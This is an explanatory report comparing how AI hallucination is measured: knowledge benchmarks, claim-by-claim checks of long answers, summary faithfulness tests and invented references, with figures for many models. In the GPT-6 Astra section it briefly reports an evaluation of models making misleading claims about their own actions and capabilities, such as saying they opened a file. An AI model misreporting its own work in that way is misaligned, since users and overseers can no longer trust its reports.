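The net score rises in every row, but the incorrect rate sometimes rises too or stays the same. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, it gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the model it displaced, but also 17 more correct ones. The leader's incorrect rate didn't change between early 2026 and August. Claude Fable 5 got about 10 more questions per 100 right than Gemini 3.1 Pro and left about 10 fewer without a full answer. In September, Jackson and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just ahead, with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was outside the top three, so it was at most about 65%, which puts its incorrect rate at 22% or lower.

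Small differences in this record mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% in November 2025 to 56% in the early 2026 listing, and Grok 4's rose from 39% to 41%, with no change of version number. Repeated runs vary less than that, with a standard deviation of at most half a point for the models that Jackson and colleagues tested ten times, so the settings, questions or grading had probably changed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the grading models for its wider intelligence index, which includes AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores on the tests affected. If AA-Omniscience was one of them, its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't fully comparable.

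The major change to the benchmark came in October 2026 with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm dropped the easy questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and repaired others that were ambiguous or contained errors, leaving 3,000 questions. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The firm warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

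Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the new version, v1.1. The 24-point difference doesn't measure the gain between the two models, because the scores come from different versions of the test. Most models score lower on v1.1, so the true gain is probably larger, though the repaired questions and the new grader may account for some of the difference.

The v1.1 scores also have sampling error. If the 3,000 questions are a random sample of those the firm could have asked, a net score of 67 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

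### Releases where the measures part

A new model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. The early 2026 listing from Jackson and colleagues has several examples, all on v1. The words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
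| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning on) | 22% | 22% | 56% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning on) | 32% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40% | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it answered more questions correctly, yet its AA hallucination rate went up. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but its wrong answers fell by almost half because it abstained far more often.

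In OpenAI's pair, by contrast, GPT-5.2 got more questions right than GPT-5.1 but also got many more wrong. The higher effort setting explains only part of the increase in wrong answers. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had the same accuracy as GPT-5.1 (38%) but answered 38% of questions wrongly, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1. Raising the effort from medium to the highest setting added about 6 percentage points to the share of correct answers and 7 to the share of wrong ones, so the extra reasoning mostly turned abstentions into answers that were no more likely to be right than wrong.

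Models with nearly the same net score can differ in how often they are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 both score almost exactly zero, but Sonnet 4.5 gave 10 more correct and 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. A user might prefer Sonnet 4.5 if they can check the answers and Sonnet 4 if they can't. Sonnet 4.6 then gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

Anthropic's larger models improved mainly through greater knowledge. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of questions right and 33% wrong. By August, Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies that it got 24% wrong. The AA hallucination rate was about the same for both models, at a little over 60%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both had a net score of 43, but accuracy rose from 65% to 67%, so the share of wrong answers must also have risen by about two points. The AA hallucination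 rate rose from about 63% to about 73%, and rounding can't explain all of that increase. The listings for the Fable models mention a "fallback", apparently a second model that takes over some requests, so a few of the answers may have come from that model.

Over a longer period, the incorrect rate has sometimes stayed the same or risen. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 30% of the questions wrong. In spring 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a net score of 20, so it got about 37% wrong. GPT-5.5 answered almost three times as many questions correctly as GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it left about half of the questions without a full answer.

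### The most knowledgeable model and the most cautious one

By December 2026 two models had reached opposite ends of this trade-off. On the v1.1 page, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12 of every 100 questions wrong and leaves about 9 unanswered or partly answered. Its AA hallucination rate, the share of those 21 questions that it answers wrongly, is about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). The lowest rate on the same page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

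A low AA hallucination rate used to be weak evidence that a model was good. In August and September 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a small model can only reach that rate by abstaining almost every time. But Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. In the early 2026 listing, the lowest rate among models that accurate was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two figures come from different versions of the test, but a change of questions and grader is unlikely to explain a drop from 50% to 4%.

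Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates on at most 2.3% of factual questions, not on 4.2%, as Voss says. The 4.2% is a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly, which make up at most 55% of the total because its accuracy is at least 45%. Its accuracy can't be above about 66%, because its net score isn't among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64. Out of 100 questions, then, it answers 45 to 66 correctly and 1 or 2 wrongly, and leaves between a third and just over half without a full answer.

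Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 is better if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, as in the net score. Depending on its exact accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer reached somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times the credit for a correct one. A learner who can't tell which of Fable's answers are false could reasonably set the penalty that high. Artificial Analysis instead puts more emphasis on accuracy, which has twice the weight of the AA hallucination rate in its overall intelligence index.

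### How far the questions resemble what people ask

In one sample question, Jackson and colleagues ask which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. In another, they ask which version of NumPy, a Python programming library, first allowed an empty list as a particular setting. Few people will ever ask a chatbot such questions. Others are closer to ordinary study. For example, a medical student might well ask how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men.

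The researchers chose questions for their difficulty, so Claude Fable 5.2's 12% incorrect rate on this test is not an estimate of how often it is wrong in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues caution against assuming that their groupings of models hold for easier or harder questions.

The AA hallucination rate might carry over better than the incorrect rate, because it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it can't give a correct one. If a pupil asks 1,000 questions and the model can't answer 20 of them correctly, the pupil would get about 11 false answers at Fable 5.2's rate and about 1 at Gemini 4 Carbon's. If so, a model's tendency to guess matters even to people who rarely ask obscure questions.

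But the rate may differ in ordinary use. The test instructs every model to admit when it doesn't know, and few users do that. The gaps in a model's knowledge may also be of a different kind. A model that has never seen the name of an Arkansas county has some chance of detecting that it is guessing, but it has less chance with a popular misconception, because the misconception appears many times in the training data and so resembles a fact it has learned.

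A closed-book question also differs from a request for an explanation because it requires one particular detail, which the model must either supply or abstain from giving. When someone asks how vaccines work, the model chooses which details to include, so it can leave out dates and names it might get wrong, or add them unprompted.

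## Long answers checked claim by claim

An explanation of how vaccines work can't be compared with a single reference answer, so testers split it into claims, look each one up and label it true or false. They then report the share of claims that are false, the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, or both.

### How the check works

The method comes from two benchmarks, FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) and LongFact (Wei and colleagues, 2024). FActScore tests models on biographies of notable people. LongFact uses questions written by a language model, which require detailed answers about either a specific object, such as a person or a place, or a broad concept. The concept questions most resemble a pupil's request for an explanation.

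*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how LongFact's checker works. A language model rewrites the answer as claims that each make sense alone. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the snippets that Google returns and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The checker sees only snippets, not full pages, so it may mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or a footnote. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look true.

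OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes a variant. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 first lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the question. Other copies of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten. Each copy is given the question and the full answer, browses the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

A claim-level error rate can fall because a model gives shorter answers. An answer with three safe, correct claims has a lower error rate than one with thirty informative claims, one of which is wrong. Fan and colleagues note that such tests therefore usually also report recall, which measures how much of the relevant content an answer covers.

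### GPT-5 on public prompts

OpenAI ran its models on the FActScore and LongFact questions with and without web search. Two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were false. In each cell, the first figure is without search and the second is with it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o only without search.

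| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |

GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, a result OpenAI emphasises, but comparing it with o3 makes the progress look greater than it was. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact. On those questions, GPT-5 Thinking mostly removed errors that earlier reasoning models had introduced. Errors on short factual questions rose and fell in a similar way around the same time. GPT-5 Thinking clearly improved on GPT-4o only on the biographies.

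Without search, every model in the table has its highest error rate on biographies. This fits the theory, since biographies are full of details that few sources mention.

LongFact can't show much further progress, because when error rates are near 1%, most of the reported errors could be correct claims that the grader wrongly flagged. Fan and colleagues list LongFact among the benchmarks that are now too easy for newer models.

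### Everyday ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's second set of prompts resembles what people ask ChatGPT. A language model with web access grades the answers for minor and major errors. The claim-level error rate counts both kinds, but the response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results from August 2025, all with search on.

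| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of flawed answers was 78% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3, and its answers contained only slightly fewer correct claims. Answers from the fast version of GPT-5 contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's, so its error count is lower partly because its answers contain fewer claims.

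GPT-4o made about as many false claims as o3 on these prompts, but far fewer on LongFact. GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong here, compared with about 1% on the public prompts with search. Everyday questions may be harder to answer correctly than encyclopedic ones, or this grader may be stricter. Either way, the error rate on LongFact isn't a safe estimate of the rate in ordinary conversation.

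To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. The remaining 25% is more than five times the 4.5% error rate measured for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. This is plausible, because checking an obscure claim takes patience, but OpenAI itself decided who was right. A grader that errs equally for every model would still rank the models correctly, so the drop from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking is more trustworthy than the 4.5% figure.

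GPT-5 Thinking's answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of its claims were false, so it made roughly 34 false claims per 100 answers. If these errors were independent, about 29 of the 100 answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only about 5. Part of the gap is probably due to false claims clustering in the same answers. The rest is due to answers with only minor errors, and the published rates aren't enough to determine how large each part is.

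#### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

In December 2025 OpenAI published new results on ChatGPT-like prompts for GPT-5.2 and its two predecessors. Lyubimova reported on the site Aigazine that the response-level error rate rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Mashable's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) gives the rates without search.

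| Model | False claims, with search | Answers with a major error, with search | Answers with a major error, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Without search, the rate fell with each release. With search, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2's gain is larger against GPT-5.1 (34% fewer flawed answers) than against GPT-5 (21% fewer). Lyubimova described a drop of 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that GPT-5.2 is "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better."

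OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), lists 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers as free of errors with search and 88.0% without. That implies error rates of 6.1% and 12.0%, slightly higher than the table's 5.8% and 10.9%. The figures for GPT-5.1 match the table. OpenAI ran the models on the launch page at maximum reasoning effort, and a difference in effort may explain the mismatch. The mismatch matters most without search, where the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is 1.8 percentage points in the table and 0.7 on the launch page.

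A bigger discrepancy is in the figures for GPT-5 Thinking. Its rate of false claims fell from 4.5% in August 2025 to 1.1% in December, but the share of its answers with major errors rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest version of each older model, but an update to the model is unlikely to have lowered one rate and raised the other. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way answers were split into claims is more likely.

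Only models from the same table are comparable. The two sets of results therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.2 gave flawed answers more often than the original GPT-5 (5.8% against 4.8%) or made less than a fifth as many false claims (0.8% against 4.5%).

The press adds to the confusion by using one term for both shares of answers and shares of claims. Mashable's 10.9% "average hallucination rate" for GPT-5.2 is a share of answers, while Lyubimova's 0.8% is a share of claims. OpenAI also reports a rate below 1% with search in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. This rate is presumably also a share of claims, since the model made a major error in 5.8% of answers overall.

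### Relative gains in 2026

OpenAI's announcements in 2026 often gave only the percentage by which errors had fallen. The Verge (2026) reports two such figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports two more for the models that replaced it in August.

| New model | Baseline | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Change |
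|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance and similar | False claims | −52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Conversations users had flagged | False claims | −37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | Answers with an error | −62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law, finance | Answers with an error | −68% |

These are large improvements, but a relative change doesn't show how many errors remain. A 68% cut could take the share of flawed answers from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%. Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong, because the first two rows count claims and the last two count answers.

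The newsletter writer karozieminski reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.5's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, while the chance that an answer contained any mistake fell by only 3%. The first figure probably means 23% fewer false claims, since a model that was already right more than 81% of the time couldn't be right 23% more often. GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer, which offset most of the gain in per-claim accuracy. If errors were independent, about a quarter more claims per answer would be enough to produce this result.

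#### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: whether the new answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the error the user reported. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer of the reported ones. The gains were largest at the settings with the least reasoning.

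OpenAI warns that the rates on this set are much higher than those in ordinary use and aren't estimates of them. The set leaves out conversations in which nobody reported a problem, which are presumably the great majority. It also misses errors that users didn't notice, such as a wrong date that a pupil couldn't recognize, so it probably contains too few of the errors that matter most in teaching.

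Choosing questions because a model failed them can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally hard questions and gets 5% wrong at random, and users flag the 50 wrong answers. If the same model answers those 50 questions again, it will get only two or three wrong, so its errors will appear to have fallen by about 95% even though the model hasn't changed. Having both the old and the new model answer afresh mostly avoids this problem, but the older model is still at a disadvantage if the flagged errors were its own and it tends to repeat them.

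So it matters which older model OpenAI used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that model's system card, explains that from August "GPT-5.6 Sol" was the name of two different models. One version ran in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while the July version remained in Codex, the company's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Astra's launch page uses the July version as its baseline. The 68% reduction in the table is for the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so Astra's gain can't be added to it.

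### The changing figure at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch page for Astra, published on 3 September 2026, initially listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. The first figures stayed up until shortly after 3 p.m. Eastern time that day, but by 5:20 p.m. they had changed to 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the next evening.

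Both models had lower reported error rates in the second version, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from about three to nearly five, before returning to about three. Other results on the page also changed, not always in OpenAI's favour, including higher scores for two of Anthropic's models on a health benchmark.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. But noise of a few points is as large as Astra's entire rate. According to the page, each score is the model's best across all levels of reasoning effort, so a user on a lower setting may see more errors.

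Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" and didn't even give the number of test items. Readers need that number to judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so two runs could differ this much by chance. With 5,000 items, the margin is about 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal but would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

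Another problem is that the benchmark probably measures false claims a model makes about its own actions and abilities, such as having opened a file, rather than errors about the world. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it as an "internal hallucination benchmark" under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. Elsewhere, OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, and the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also about three. Quoting 4.2% as the share of Astra's explanations that contain a factual error would therefore be wrong.

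### HalluHard

Outside researchers, Fan and colleagues, have built a much harder test of long answers called HalluHard. It has 950 opening questions on law, published research, medical guidelines and programming. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The researchers chose papers that old because the models' training data should include them.

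Each test is a conversation in which the model gives three answers. It answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by a second language model that plays the user and bases its question on the conversation so far. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, then samples five claims from each answer. For each claim, it looks for the cited source and reads it, including PDFs, to check whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the right paper. The claim fails the second check because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't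 exist, and scores whole answers rather than individual claims.

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims to test the judge. It agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. LongFact's checker, which uses only snippets, did worse on the second question, at 81.8%.

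| Area | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

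The average mixes two units, since the first three rows are shares of claims and the fourth is a share of answers. It also describes models from late 2025, now a year old. Still, the results independently support the progress that OpenAI reported, since GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking in every area without search. Larger models also beat smaller ones from the same family, with GPT-5-nano at 85.1%.

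#### Why the rates are so much higher than OpenAI's

Without search, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong on LongFact's concept questions and 83.8% wrong on HalluHard's medical questions. The model is the same, so the difference comes from the tests.

The most important cause is the demand for citations. OpenAI's grader checks whether a claim is true, while HalluHard's judge checks whether the source the model cited supports it. A model can therefore fail by describing a treatment correctly but citing the wrong guideline. In the terms used here, HalluHard measures faithfulness to a cited source more than factuality. Without search, the model must also recall which document contains which detail, which most people couldn't do either.

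The subjects are also obscure. A paper with ten citations has little coverage on the web, while LongFact's topics have plenty. The sampling raises the error rate further because the judge takes only claims that come with a citation, which leaves many of an answer's safe background statements out of the total.

HalluHard's rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an explanation of photosynthesis is wrong. They are more relevant to a student who asks for an essay with references. The high rates are a good reason to check those references, even when the essay's main points are right.

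In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models 350 short questions about obscure and invented subjects. Models tended to abstain when asked about an artwork or a paper that didn't exist, but often gave false details about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess.

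More reasoning did not always reduce errors. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every effort level. Longer reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more references, and so more opportunities for error.

#### Errors in later turns

In the areas where models had to give citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later.

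That is direct evidence that errors carry over, but at least 80% of the bad references did not come back. Errors may also increase in later answers because follow-up questions usually ask for more detail, and models are weakest on details. In programming conversations, by contrast, later answers had fewer errors, and the researchers found that the questions became narrower and easier, moving from "build X" to "fix this function". So the difficulty of the follow-up probably matters at least as much as the earlier mistake. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that planting an error at the start of a biography didn't make the rest of it less accurate.

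The risk for a pupil in a long tutoring session is that the chatbot repeats a false fact or reference several answers later, and the pupil may take the repetition as confirmation.

### What web search changes

Search helps most when a question has a short answer published online. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, and Fan and colleagues report 95.1% for the same model with search. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so little room for improvement remains.

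Search has a smaller but still substantial effect on long answers. It cut GPT-5 Thinking's false claims by 73% in biographies, which are full of details that are easy to look up, and by about 40% on LongFact. On everyday prompts, it cut the share of answers with a major error by 57% for GPT-5, 31% for GPT-5.1 and about half for GPT-5.2. On HalluHard, it halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by 29%.

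Search doesn't always improve accuracy. With search, o4-mini made slightly more false claims about concepts. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5 on programming. Both HalluHard differences are small enough to be chance, but neither is evidence that search helped.

On HalluHard's research questions, models with search still made claims their sources didn't support much more often than they gave wrong or invented references. Search reduced GPT-5.2's wrong or invented references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, and its unsupported claims from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong or invented references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. A search result is enough to confirm that a paper exists, but the details are in the full text, often in a PDF that the model couldn't open. Claude also cited more encyclopedic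 pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read correctly.

Whether a learner gets this benefit depends on the product. ChatGPT searches by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, the interface other companies use to build on its models, don't use search. A tutoring app without search could run the same model as ChatGPT but give about twice as many answers with a major error, going by GPT-5.2's results.

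## Summaries, references and software packages

Even when a chatbot has the text it needs, from a web search or an uploaded chapter, it can add details that the text doesn't contain. A tester can find these additions by comparing the answer with its source. Invented references and software packages are also relatively easy to detect, because indexes list published papers and public registries list packages. Checking them requires less judgement than checking an explanation, but the measured rate still depends on which index or registry testers use and what they count.

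### Summaries of a supplied article

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a firm's own documents, runs a well-known public test of summaries. Vectara asks each model to summarise an article in at most 20% of its length, using only what the article contains. A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which Vectara also sells, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated and publishes the share of summaries that fail, which is a response-level error rate. Replies in which a model says it can't summarise an article don't count towards this rate, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model did summarise.

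Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* first tested models on summaries of about 1,000 articles. By August 2025, the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 0.8%, or six to eight failed summaries each. With so few failures, the order of the top models was largely due to chance.

In late 2025 Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and education. About half are complex, including a passage on start-up settings from a processor's reference manual. The top models' error rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models are now about a year old.

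Vectara had changed the articles, the wording of the instruction and possibly the version of the detector, but the models had not become less reliable. Longer articles also leave room for longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. As expected, the rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

A low rate on this test is a poor guide to how much a model knows or how well it explains something from memory, because the article supplies every fact. A program that copied out the article's first few sentences would get a nearly perfect score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience when it came out in November 2025, but it didn't make Vectara's top 25. Vectara's test is relevant to a pupil who pastes in a chapter and wants a summary of only that chapter.

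### Why some reasoning models did worse

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four reasoning models with simpler models from the same companies, using the old articles. DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5. The rates for OpenAI's o1 and Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash were only 0.9 and 0.5 points higher than those of their simpler counterparts, and with about 1,000 articles, differences that small could be chance. The pattern resembles the rise on PersonQA from o1 to o3 and o4-mini.

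To test whether the reasoning steps caused the errors, Vectara pasted R1's steps into V3's prompt. V3's error rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. Vectara therefore suspects that R1 was "overhelping", or adding relevant facts that the article left out. For example, one article named only the hosts of *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. That is true but not in the article, so it counts as an error in a test of faithfulness, though it misleads no one.

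Five people then reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which the detector had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. They found unsupported additions in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The additions were harmless in 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 and 12 where they were not. So almost all of R1's excess in this sample was harmless. The sample can't give overall rates, because Vectara chose only pairs where the detector's verdicts differed. The detector was also wrong about some summaries, as its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 88% of R1's but only 70% of V3's.

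A different judge can reverse the comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes Vectara's original leaderboard and a second effort, prompted by the limits of existing detectors, that uses FaithJudge, a language model given examples of errors labelled by people before it grades. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 15.9%, while the reasoning models o3-mini, an updated DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 12.5%, 9.8% and 6.7%. On Vectara's old articles, the rates were 0.8% for o3-mini and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were different, so the judge may not explain all of the increase.

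There is still no good evidence that better reasoning in itself makes models less factual. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specific change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability, though they stress that the question remains open. The nearest evidence to the contrary is about software tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) report that strengthening a model's reasoning increases "tool hallucination", which includes calling tools that don't exist.

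### Invented references

A model that writes a reference without searching has to recall the title, authors, journal and year, and it often makes up some or all of them. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, like those American first-year students write. In these papers, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's didn't exist.

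In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o, then about a year old (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). It invented 35 of 176 references (20%), and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. These results suggest no improvement since GPT-4, but the two tests covered different topics, and topic had a large effect. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression and almost 30% on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. When an invented reference included a digital object identifier (a permanent link to a publication), the link usually led to a real but unrelated article.

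Several 2026 studies tested many models at once. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% of references from a DeepSeek model were invalid, compared with 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the rates for ten models ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models in that study gave fewer references than the others for the same prompts, so they had fewer chances to invent one.

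Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison between model generations in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. Software searched four indexes for each title the models gave, and people reviewed the possible matches. In the table, a reference counts as real only if at least one of its identifiers leads to the right paper.

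| Model | Real references, share of all responses | Correct author list, share of real references | Every field correct, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% | at most about 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |

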